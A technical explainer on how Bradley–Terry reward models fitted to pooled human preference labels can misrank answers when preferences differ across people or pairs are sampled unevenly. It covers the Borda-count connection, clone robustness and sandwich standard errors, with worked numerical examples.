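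Suppose half of all people assign utilities of 4, 2 and 0 to answers A, B and C, and the other half don't care which answer they get. If labelers see the three pairs equally often, the fitted scores converge to 0.63, 0 and −0.63.

| Pair | Pooled win rate | Log odds | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 69.0% | 0.80 | 65.2% |
| B over C | 69.0% | 0.80 | 65.2% |
| A over C | 74.1% | 1.05 | 77.9% |

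Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A over C would be 1.60, the sum of the log odds of A over B and B over C. Nobody in this population prefers B to A or C to B. People differ only in how much they care, which is enough to make the model false. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model.

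A larger reward model cannot remove this misfit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part arises when the network's representation treats different answers as identical, and the other when no scores can fit the preferences among the answers it does distinguish. In their example, two-thirds majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the network can't tell A from C, it has to predict that A beats C 50% of the time, when the true rate is 33%. If it can tell all three apart, there are still no scores that fit the cycle.

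In experiments on three preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that as the representation became richer, the first part shrank and the second grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. That minimum probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, because a finer representation can reproduce any scores a coarser one allows, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise.

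### A perfect fit to an unintended quantity

With only two answers, the fit is always exact, but the scores can still be misleading. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which a majority slightly prefers one answer and a minority strongly prefers the other. For example:

| Group | Share of people | Utility of X minus utility of Y | How often they pick X |
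|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for X | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Firm preference for Y | 30% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.8 on average | 51.4% |

X wins 51.4% of the pooled comparisons, so its score converges to 0.055 above Y's. Average utility favors Y by 0.8.

In the three-answer example, the model predicts every win rate wrongly but ranks the answers in order of their average utility. In this example, it predicts the win rate perfectly but reverses that order. A test of fit could detect the wrong win rates but not the reversed ranking. Premise 1 of the argument from consistency holds in this example, and premise 4 fails if the designers want average utility.

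The harm has no upper limit. If the minority favored Y by 50 instead of 5, X would still win 51.2% of comparisons, even though Y's average utility would be 14.3 higher than X's. People who favor Y by 5 already pick it 99.3% of the time, so a stronger preference can barely change the results.

Pooling does little harm when everyone is close to indifferent, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. If we divide all the utilities in the table by ten, X wins 48.1% of comparisons and scores 0.077 below Y, close to the average gap of 0.08. The ranking is then correct, even though the relative strength of people's preferences hasn't changed.

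### How the fit discounts firm preferences

Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for this discounting when utility is a weighted sum of features. Let z be the difference in features between two answers and c the weights of one person, who picks the first answer with probability σ(c·z). Assume that z follows a normal distribution centered on zero. The weights fitted to the pooled labels then converge to a multiple of

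the average over people of w(c) c, where w(c) = E[σ(c·z)(1 − σ(c·z))].

The factor w(c) is the average variance of that person's labels. It is largest for people who choose almost at random and smallest for people who nearly always choose the same way.

Predicted and observed totals match for each feature, so the average of σ(ĉ·z)z under the fitted weights ĉ equals the average of σ(c·z)z over the actual population. For independent normal features with variance 1, the average of σ(c·z)z is w(c)c by Stein's lemma. Applying the lemma to both sides gives the formula, and correlations between features cancel out.

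The product w(c)c determines how far each person pulls the fitted weights toward their own. For these standardized features, the pull depends on the overall strength of the person's preferences, the length of c:

| Strength of preferences | Weight w | Pull (weight × strength) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |

The formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that the fit limits the influence of people with extremely firm preferences, rather than ignoring them as the paper concludes. As preferences get stronger, a person's weight in the fit tends to zero, but strength grows at the same rate as the weight falls, so the person's pull levels off at about 0.40. Suppose half of all people care only about accuracy, with strength 1, and the other half care only about brevity, with strength 10. On average, people value brevity ten times as much as accuracy,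 but the fitted weight on brevity is only 1.9 times the weight on accuracy.

The fit can also reward a feature that people on average don't value. In a counterexample from the same paper, half of the population has weights of 2 and −1 on two features, and the other half has weights of 0 and 1. If the features are accuracy and humor, their average weights are 1 and 0. But the fit gives humor about 0.23 times the weight of accuracy, because the people who like humor have weaker preferences overall, so the fit discounts their preferences less.

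Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people to estimate how large such errors are in more realistic data. They prompted a language model with summaries of real people's survey answers, estimated a utility function for each simulated person, and treated these functions as the truth. A standard fit to the pooled labels disagreed with average utility on 11.6% of 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. When they increased the spread of preferences about three and a half times, the figure rose to 18.2%. Some of this may be sampling error, since each utility function had 2,880 weights, but the increase suggests that disagreement among people also contributes.

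### A middling answer that wins narrowly

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Two groups prefer medium to short by 1 unit of utility, so each picks medium 73.1% of the time. The remaining group prefers short by 3 and picks medium 4.7% of the time. Overall, medium beats short 50.3% of the time, and by symmetry it beats long equally often. Short and long tie. A Bradley–Terry model fits these win rates exactly and scores medium 0.013 above the other two, even though medium has the lowest average utility.

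Distinguishing a win rate of 50.3% from 50% with 95% confidence would take about 95,000 labels on one pair. With fewer labels, chance may decide the order. Collecting more will make developers surer that medium is best.

The result also depends on β, which measures how steeply people's choices respond to differences in utility. So far β has been 1. If it were 0.5, people would pick i over j with probability σ(0.5(u_k(i) − u_k(j))), and medium would win only 47.6% of its comparisons. The fit would then rank medium last, as average utility does, even though the utilities haven't changed.

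Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for the four response options among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With equal sampling, the third option had the highest Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice. The fourth option, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. The survey covered people's own plans rather than what they want from a chatbot, but the result shows that realistic divisions of opinion can produce the effect.

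### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted preference model ranks answers by average utility when disagreement behaves like random noise. A person's utility for an answer may be above or below the population's average, and these deviations must be independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. Labelers must also see all pairs equally often. The result also requires a technical condition that rules out unusual distributions with gaps around zero. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy it.

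Suppose A has a higher average utility than B. Against any third answer, A and B have the same spread of deviations, so A wins at least as often as B. A also wins more than half of its direct comparisons with B. A therefore has the higher Borda count, and so the higher score. Randomness in each person's own choices doesn't affect the argument, because we can count it as part of the deviations.

Real disagreement often violates these conditions. Some answers are more controversial than others. In the summary example, everyone gives the medium summary a utility of 1, but utilities for the long one range from 0 to 4. A person's deviations also tend to be correlated across answers, since someone who likes one long answer will probably like others.

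Aouad and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for majorities to be right. If people's utility gaps for each pair of answers are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Under this symmetry, an average gap of zero gives a win rate of 50%, and a higher average gap raises it. The accuracy and humor example satisfies this condition, so every majority there is correct even though the fitted weights are biased. The sign estimator, covered in a later section, relies on this result.

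A preference model can rank answers wrongly even when it has a separate score for each answer and the majority is right about every pair. The earlier win rates of 60%, 60% and 90% can come from people who always pick the answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give A a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair the majority prefers the answer with the higher average, but the fitted model still ranks B first, as before.

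### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average utility

Replacing maximum likelihood with another method would not solve the problem in general. X's win rate of 51.4% could also come from a population in which everyone favors X by 0.055. Average utility favors X in that population and Y in the original one, but the labels have the same distribution in both. Any rule that uses only those labels must give the same ranking for both populations, and it will be wrong for one of them.

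Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the same impossibility for people who always pick the answer they prefer. If half of them value B at 3 more than A and the other half value it at 1 less, B has the higher average utility. If half value B at 1 more and the other half at 3 less, A has the higher average utility. B wins half the time in both cases.

Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous curve relating utility gaps to choices. One of their proofs takes an arbitrary population, makes most people indifferent, and strengthens the preferences of the rest to compensate. If 99% become indifferent and the other 1% have their utilities multiplied by 100, every average utility stays the same, but every pooled win rate lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. Making the minority smaller and its preferences stronger brings the win rates arbitrarily close to 50%, so no fixed number of labels can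 guarantee a ranking better than guesswork. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the only exception is a straight-line relationship between utility gaps and win rates, because the average win rate then equals the win rate at the average utility gap.

These results apply to anonymous data with one comparison per person. The labels contain more information if the same person compares X and Y twice and the two choices are independent given that person's utilities. People would repeat their first choice 50% of the time in the population where everyone favors X by 0.055, and 72% of the time in the population with a firm minority. Halpern and colleagues report that, when utilities are weighted sums of features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions.

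### Whether average utility is the right target

So far, average utility has served as the standard for judging the fit, but researchers disagree about whether it should.

One argument for adding up individual utilities comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Aouad and colleagues cite. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose consistently among gambles, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be the sum of individual utilities, up to a choice of scale.

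Shirali and colleagues add an argument based on what comparisons can determine. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, so a ranking that depends on the constant is arbitrary. Suppose designers want to maximize the utility of the worst-off group. In the summary table, medium is best by this standard, because it gives everyone 1, while the other two lengths leave someone with 0. Now add 4 to all the utilities of groups 2 and 3. Everyone's choices stay the same, but long is now best, since it gives every group 4. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, any way of combining people's utilities for an answer that avoids this problem must be a weighted sum. They then argue for equal weights, because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

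Their theorem doesn't rule out Borda count, which is outside the class of rules they consider because it judges an answer by comparing it with others. They also see the choice of rule as a social and political question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Both arguments face the difficulty of interpreting a unit of utility. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two options in a person's utility is the log odds that the person chooses one over the other. If two people care equally but one reads more carefully, the careful reader will make more consistent choices and appear to have stronger preferences. In the experiment with angled lines, people's sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. Averaging such utilities gives more weight to consistent labelers, whether or not they have more at stake. Harsanyi's utilities describe choices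 among gambles, and they need not match the log odds of noisy choices between answers.

Average utility also doesn't reflect how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first. Nash welfare multiplies utilities instead of adding them, so for two people, one from each half, the first answer scores 4 and the second scores 3.

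Borda count limits the influence of any one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always pick the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across their individual rankings. A person's top answer therefore counts the same whether they like it slightly or passionately. This is bad for the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it also stops a few fanatics from determining what everyone sees. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

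Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. The medium summary is an example of both. However, Borda count reflects strong objections only when people rank many other answers above the one they dislike. With two answers, it is the same as majority rule and picks X even though 30% of people firmly oppose it.

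Borda count can also reward dishonest labels, a weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues take from voting theory. In the earlier example with five people and three colors, red won with seven votes to blue's six. If blue's three supporters had falsely labeled green as better than red, blue would have won with six votes to green's five and red's four.

Supporters of majority rule want the highest score to go to a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer in direct comparisons. As earlier examples showed, a Bradley–Terry fit can violate this. Majority rule doesn't require comparing utilities between people, but it ignores strength of preference and gives no ranking when the majorities form a cycle.

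### The reply that single labels restore majority rule

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why training on human preferences works so well if it violates basic principles of voting. They argue that the violations disappear in the data developers actually collect. They assume that developers save money by having exactly one labeler compare each pair of answers, so each win rate in the dataset is 0 or 1. They prove that if one answer wins all its comparisons, the fitted model ranks it first, and that if the labels form a complete ranking, the model reproduces it.

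The proof uses the fact that, with one label per pair, an answer's Borda count is the number of rivals it beats. An answer that beats all n − 1 rivals must come first, because every other answer has lost at least once. A small penalty on large scores keeps that answer's score finite.

The theorem is correct, but each majority in it is just one person's label. In the earlier population, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If three randomly chosen people each label one pair, A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. The dataset is therefore as likely to make B the winner as A, although most people prefer A to B. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If it can't distinguish them, it effectively averages their labels, so the win rates are again fractions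 rather than 0 or 1.

Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of labels. For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects already do this. If the dataset covers every pair, the scores then rank answers by how many others they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner is then sure to come first, but the procedure discards even more information about strength of preference, and would turn the medium summary's 50.3% win rates into unanimous victories.

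Xiao and colleagues also question whether a chatbot should always give the winning answer. They propose a method that, for people with complete rankings, gives each answer as often as people rank it first. In the color example, the chatbot would answer blue 60% of the time, red 40% and green never, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit gives red the highest score.

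## How the choice of pairs changes the answer

Most of the rankings in the last three sections are based on the assumption that labelers see every pair equally often. Few datasets come close to that, because developers compare whatever answers their models produce, and some kinds of answer are far more common than others. Uneven sampling only makes some score gaps more precise than others if the Bradley–Terry model is true, but if the model is false, it changes the scores that the fit converges to, and sometimes their order.

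### Precision under a true model, a different limit under a false one

Fitting chooses scores so that each item's errors (predicted minus actual win rates), weighted by how often each pair appears, add up to zero. If the model is true, the true scores make every error zero, so they meet this condition for any mix of pairs. If the model is false, some errors remain, and they cancel only for the mix of pairs in the data, so a different mix generally gives different scores.

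Suppose three answers are equally good and developers collect 10,000 comparisons. If they divide these evenly among the three pairs, each estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.028. If 80% of the comparisons go to A and B and 10% to each of the other pairs, the standard error falls to 0.022 for the gap between A and B and rises to 0.046 for the other two. The estimated gaps converge to zero under both designs.

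Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the limit is the same for every way of sampling the answers only if the Bradley–Terry model is true. Suppose the limit doesn't depend on the sampling. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the scores must match A's win rate over B almost exactly. Since the scores stay the same however close that share gets to 100%, they must match it exactly. The same argument works for every other pair, so the scores fit all the win rates, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The theorem is about direct preference optimization, but it also applies here because the loss is the same function of the scores.

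### Three rankings from one cycle

In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are sampled equally, the three scores tend to the same value. Now suppose that the pair A and B makes up 80% of the comparisons and the other two pairs 10% each.

C faces A and B equally often and wins half of its comparisons overall, so its score must lie exactly halfway between theirs. If A's score is x, C's is 0 and B's is −x, matching A's wins requires

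0.8 σ(2x) + 0.1 σ(x) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.66.

The solution is x ≈ 0.54. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 75% of the time, which is close to the truth. It also predicts that A beats C and that C beats B, each 63% of the time, but the true rate for both is 20%. The model therefore ranks two of the three pairs against an 80% majority.

Sampling a different pair heavily rotates the ranking:

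| Pair with 80% of comparisons | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B and C | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 | B, A, C |
| C and A | −0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | C, B, A |

Three teams could study the same people with these three designs, each using a consistent procedure. More labels would make each team more certain of its own ranking but would never bring the three rankings into agreement.

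A small imbalance is enough to break the tie. If the pair A and B gets 40% of the comparisons and the other two pairs get 30% each, A leads B by 0.22. With a split of 34%, 33% and 33%, A still leads, but only by about 0.02.

### When answers are drawn independently

Suppose developers pick both answers in each pair independently from the same source, which produces answer i with probability μ_i. The share of comparisons that fall on i and j is then proportional to μ_i μ_j. Put this into the wins-matching condition for item i, and the factor μ_i cancels:

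Σ_{j≠i} μ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_{j≠i} μ_j p_ij.

As in the proof for equal sampling, adding μ_i/2 to both sides turns the left side into one increasing function of r_i, the same for all items. The scores therefore have the same order as

B_i = Σ_j μ_j p_ij, with p_ii = 1/2.

B_i is a weighted Borda count, the rate at which item i beats an opponent drawn from the source. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimization. When all the μ_i are equal, B_i gives the ordinary Borda ranking.

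The cycle fits this pattern. Drawing the two answers in each pair independently produces the 80/10/10 split if A and B each have probability 8/17, C has probability 1/17, and pairs of identical answers are discarded. The weighted Borda counts are 62% for A, 50% for C and 38% for B.

The formula also shows how much a weak answer can matter. In an earlier example, A beats B and C 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and equal sampling puts B first. Subtracting the two counts gives

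B_A − B_B = 0.1 μ_A + 0.1 μ_B − 0.3 μ_C,

which is positive when C makes up less than a quarter of the draws. So whether A or B comes first depends on how often the source produces C, an answer that nobody is considering for first place.

Chen and colleagues study identity preference optimization, a relative of direct preference optimization that ranks answers by the same weighted count, so their results on rankings apply to both methods. They show that for any number of answers above two, there are transitive preferences under which the choice of μ can put the best answer in any position except last. It can't come last because the counts, weighted by μ, always average 50%, and the best answer wins every majority, so its count is at least 50%.

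They also show that some choice of μ always puts such a winner first. Drawing the winner very often is enough, because every other answer is then judged mainly against the winner, and loses. But developers would have to know the winner, or estimate the win rates, before choosing μ.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, the scores are in the right order for every μ, though the gaps between them can change. If A beats B more than half the time, A does at least as well as B against every opponent, so no weighting of the opponents can reverse their order.

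### When pairs are drawn jointly

Developers often choose the two answers together, for example by pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or an answer with an edited version of itself. The factor μ_i then no longer cancels, because different answers are compared with different mixes of other answers, and the guarantee no longer holds. We need at least four answers to see this, because with three we can choose μ to reproduce any set of positive pair shares.

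Suppose all labelers rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, but each label has a 30% chance of being a mistake. The better answer then wins 70% of the time in every pair, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose also that three pairs (A and D, C and D, B and C) each get 30% of the comparisons, and the other three pairs share the remaining 10%. With D's score set to 0, the fitted scores converge to 1.05 for A, 1.29 for B and 0.62 for C. B comes first, even though A beats every other answer 70% of the time and labelers see all six pairs.

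A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.85. A mostly meets D, so it scores about 0.85 above D. B mostly meets C, and C meets D as often as it meets B, so B's lead over D is the sum of two such leads, which puts B above A. Direct comparisons between A and B favor A, but they are too rare to reverse the order.

### How small a change is enough

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses:

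| Response | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two responses are equally common in the data. If the third makes up 2% of the draws, the fit ranks the second response highest, as average utility does. At 4%, the fit ranks the first response highest.

The change happens at about 3.7%. The threshold is low because the first two responses are nearly tied, with the second winning 50.2% of their direct comparisons. The first does better against the third (57% compared with 52%), so including the third response in slightly more comparisons is enough to put the first ahead. Near the crossing point, the gap in scores is below 0.005, too small to detect reliably with a dataset of ordinary size. With equal shares, the first response leads by about 0.07, which is detectable with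 a large dataset.

The same authors looked for this sensitivity in opinion surveys. In the Pew question about electric vehicles from the previous section, moving 20% of the draws from some options to others was enough to change which option came first.

They then repeated the analysis for 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. In 306 of them, some choice of shares would change the ranking, and in 136 some choice would change the top option. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the draws would be enough to change the ranking. In the remaining 80% of questions, the ranking was the same for every choice of shares.

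The respondents each picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs, so Shirali and colleagues inferred the pairwise win rates behind these figures from a choice model, treating each political group as having a single set of utilities. They also searched for the smallest change that would alter each ranking, and an accidental imbalance of the same size would often not alter it. Still, imbalances of 20% or more must be common among answers sampled from a language model, because nothing makes the model produce different kinds of answer equally often.

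### Near-duplicates

An exact answer rarely appears twice in a typical reward-modeling dataset, so the relevant share is that of a group of answers that the network scores alike. Adding reworded versions of an answer increases its group's share.

In the example where B comes first if C makes up more than a quarter of the draws, the winner can change even though the labelers' preferences stay the same. With one copy of each answer, C's share is a third, and B wins. If the model that writes the answers also produces a reworded A and a reworded B, C's share falls to a fifth, and A wins. Adding two rewordings of C to these five answers would raise its share to three in seven and put B back in first place.

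Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) turn this into a formal requirement in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes every score by as little as we like. They assume each person's utility changes smoothly between similar answers, and prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on squared scores, fails the requirement.

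Their remedy is to weight the likelihood. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. For example, suppose the space is a square and the dataset has answers at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-duplicate beside the last one, those two answers get weights of 0.025 and 0.395, and the other weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-duplicates' combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the difference vanishes as they get closer.

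Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones (near-duplicates). They tested the weighted and standard fits on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of labeler who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-duplicates to the data, the topic with the highest average score under the standard fit changed from romance to art. The averages under the weighted fit barely changed.

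This was a single prompt with simulated labelers, and the paper does not establish how common harmful duplicates are in practice. Developers also have to choose the space of answers and how to measure distance in it. The weighted scores still rank answers by a Borda count, but with the new weights in place of μ, so the method replaces accidental shares with shares set by the geometry of the space. Whether the new shares are better depends on the space chosen. In the main Paris experiment, the space was a cube in the high-dimensional space of numerical representations of text, and most points in such a cube correspond to nothing anyone would write.

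### Pairs chosen as the results come in

Labels are expensive, so some procedures use earlier results to decide which pair to show next. Schools where teachers grade essays by comparing them two at a time have used such methods for years. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, point out that when the choice of pairs depends on earlier outcomes, the observations are no longer independent and the estimates can be biased. They also cite Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive selection artificially inflates the usual measure of reliability.

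A Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model provably converges under adaptive selection if the procedure sometimes picks a pair at random. The random picks prevent the procedure from never revisiting a pair after a few unlucky results. But the theorem is about recovering the items' true abilities, which don't exist when preferences are cyclic.

With a false model, the scores determine which pairs labelers see, and those pairs determine the next scores. Suppose developers collect fresh labels in rounds for the earlier 80% cycle. In each round, they assign 80% of the labels to the two answers that scored highest in the previous round and 10% to each of the other two pairs. If the first ranking is A, C, B, the second round concentrates on A and C. C beats A, so the new ranking is C, B, A. The third round concentrates on C and B and gives B, A, C. The fourth concentrates on B and A and gives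 A, C, B again. More labels per round would only make the rotation more regular.

Something similar can happen when the model in training writes the answers that labelers compare. The model's current output distribution then determines μ, so μ changes with each round of training. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) analyzes this kind of loop for fairly weak preferences. It shows that the first round follows each answer's average preference against the starting model's own answers, and that the non-transitive part of the preferences affects training from the second round on.

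Chen and colleagues work out when such a loop fails to settle. In their version of direct preference optimization, some of the answers come from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. We apply their condition to our cycle, with the starting model as a fixed reference. If all the answers come from the current policy, the condition implies that the policy keeps oscillating around an even mix of the three answers when the KL penalty λ is below about 0.69. If only half come from the current policy, the threshold falls to about 0.35.

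They also simulated the loop for identity preference optimization on 118 cyclic sets of four answers built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The oscillations grew when the policy supplied more of the answers or the penalty was weaker. The preference cycles came partly from the construction, which judged each pair on a randomly chosen quality, so the simulation provides evidence about what happens when preferences are cyclic but little evidence about how often they are.

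### Whether broad coverage solves the problem

Covering more kinds of comparison helps, because unseen pairs have no influence on the fit and rare pairs make the scores imprecise. Developers might therefore attribute all this to thin data and argue that a dataset with enough of every kind of comparison would be safe.

Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage by what they call connectivity, which is low when two score functions can make nearly the same predictions for the training pairs but disagree about the test answers. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on a separate set of comparisons from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of prompts and answers. SHP's connectivity was 5 to 18 times that of two safety-focused datasets, and training on it gave 78% accuracy, compared with 74% and 75% for those two. Training on UltraFeedback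 itself gave 82%, despite a lower connectivity than SHP, because the fitted gaps between scores were larger. The datasets also differ in their labelers and instructions, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

Including every pair in the dataset does not remove the dependence on sampling, however, because the limit depends on the proportions of the pairs. Labelers saw every pair in the cycle and in the example with four answers, and the calculations assumed unlimited labels. Shirali and colleagues stress the same point about their example.

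If the data cover every pair, even if some only rarely, developers can choose what share each pair should have and weight its comparisons by the desired share divided by the actual one. The fit then converges to the scores for the desired shares. In the cycle, giving each comparison of A and B one eighth of the weight of the others restores the tie. The result is less precise, however, because it relies heavily on the rare pairs.

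Giving every pair an equal share of the comparisons isn't neutral, because the shares depend on the list of answers, and a reworded answer changes the list. Equal shares also don't recover the scores that best describe the log odds. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that with win-or-lose labels, even a careful design can't guarantee clean recovery, because the fit compares probabilities, which are a nonlinear (logistic) function of the log odds. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids the dependence on sampling by defining its scores as the unweighted least-squares fit to the log odds, which fixes the weight of every pair before anyone collects labels.

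Developers could also weight answers by how often the finished chatbot would produce them, so that an answer's score reflects how it compares with what users would otherwise see. But those frequencies depend on the reward model the developers are still fitting.

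## What standard errors and tests of fit can reveal

Developers can compute a standard error for every fitted score gap and test whether the scores reproduce the observed win rates. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the pseudo-true value, and the test of fit measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Neither depends on the distance between the pseudo-true value and the intended quantity.

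### Sampling error and the error that remains

The total error of any estimate splits into two parts:

estimate − intended quantity = (estimate − pseudo-true value) + (pseudo-true value − intended quantity).

The error in a misspecified preference model's estimates has two parts. One is sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The other comes from the misspecification and stays the same however many comparisons developers collect from the same population in the same way.

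In the earlier two-answer example, 70% of people mildly prefer X and 30% firmly prefer Y. X wins 51.4% of the pooled comparisons, so X's fitted lead over Y converges to 0.055, but X's average utility is 0.8 lower than Y's. If the designers want average utility, the second part of the error is 0.855 at every sample size.

| Comparisons | Standard error of the gap | Typical total error (root mean square) | Chance that the fit ranks Y first |
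|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.88 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.86 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.86 | 0.3% |

The last column comes from the normal approximation. The fit ranks Y first when X wins fewer than half of the comparisons. With 100 comparisons, X's share of the wins has a mean of 51.4% and a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, so 50% is 0.275 standard errors below the mean, and the chance that the fit ranks Y first is 39%. With 10,000 comparisons, 50% is 2.75 standard errors below the mean, and the chance falls to 0.3%.

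Choosing X instead of Y lowers people's average utility by 0.8. Someone who ignored the labels and flipped a coin would choose X half the time, for an average loss of 0.40. The average loss is 0.49 with the fit to 100 labels and 0.80 with the fit to 10,000 labels.

Confidence intervals also become more misleading as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, a typical 95% interval for X's lead runs from −0.82 to 0.93, which includes the average utility gap of −0.8. The interval narrows to between −0.34 and 0.45 with 100 comparisons and to between 0.02 and 0.09 with 10,000, and both of these exclude −0.8.

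More labels help on any pair that the pseudo-true scores rank correctly, and that may well be most pairs. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the pooled fit ranked about 88% of pairs the same way as average utility.

### The sandwich variance

The usual formula for a standard error assumes the model is true. *5601 Notes* (Geyer, 2013) derives a replacement that also works when the model is false. The argument goes roughly as follows for m independent observations and a single parameter θ.

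1. At the pseudo-true value θ*, the slope of one observation's log-likelihood is zero on average but varies from one observation to the next. Call its variance V. The total slope over m observations is then typically about √(mV) away from zero.
2. Let J be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at θ*, meaning minus its second derivative. Moving θ by a small amount d changes the total slope by about mJd.
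3. The total slope is zero at the estimate, so the estimate must lie about √(mV)/(mJ) from θ*.

Squaring that distance gives a variance of V/(mJ²). With several parameters, V and J are matrices, and the formula becomes

variance of the estimate ≈ (1/m) J⁻¹ V J⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because V sits between two copies of J⁻¹. Breheny (2025) explains in *Likelihood with an incorrect model* that J measures how sensitive the slope is to the parameters, and V measures how random the slope is. Greater sensitivity makes the estimate more precise, while greater randomness makes it less precise. If the model is true, V equals J and the formula reduces to the usual J⁻¹/m.

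The formula applies directly to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, since Liu and colleagues show that fitting one is logistic regression on feature differences. Suppose the first answer in a pair wins with true probability p and the model predicts s. That pair contributes to J in proportion to s(1 − s), and to V in proportion to

p(1 − p) + (p − s)².

The first term is the randomness of the labels. The second arises because a false model gives slightly different scores for slightly different mixes of pairs, and the mix varies by chance between datasets. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) stress in *Models as Approximations I* that this second source of variation exists even when the outcomes have no randomness. Misspecification therefore adds sampling variability to the estimates, which the usual formula leaves out.

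The correction leaves the coefficients unchanged but can have a large effect on their standard errors. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear regression for the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. For the percentage of industrial property, the sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the usual one, and the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error fell from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the sandwich standard error was 0.58 times the usual one.

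The correction is often small for Bradley–Terry scores. The table uses the earlier example in which A beats B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, with 10,000 comparisons spread at random over the three pairs.

| Gap | Pseudo-true value | Usual standard error | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| A over C | 1.03 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| B over C | 1.17 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

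Either formula gives a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.20 for B's lead over A. Developers would conclude with great confidence that B outranks A, although people prefer A to B 60% of the time.

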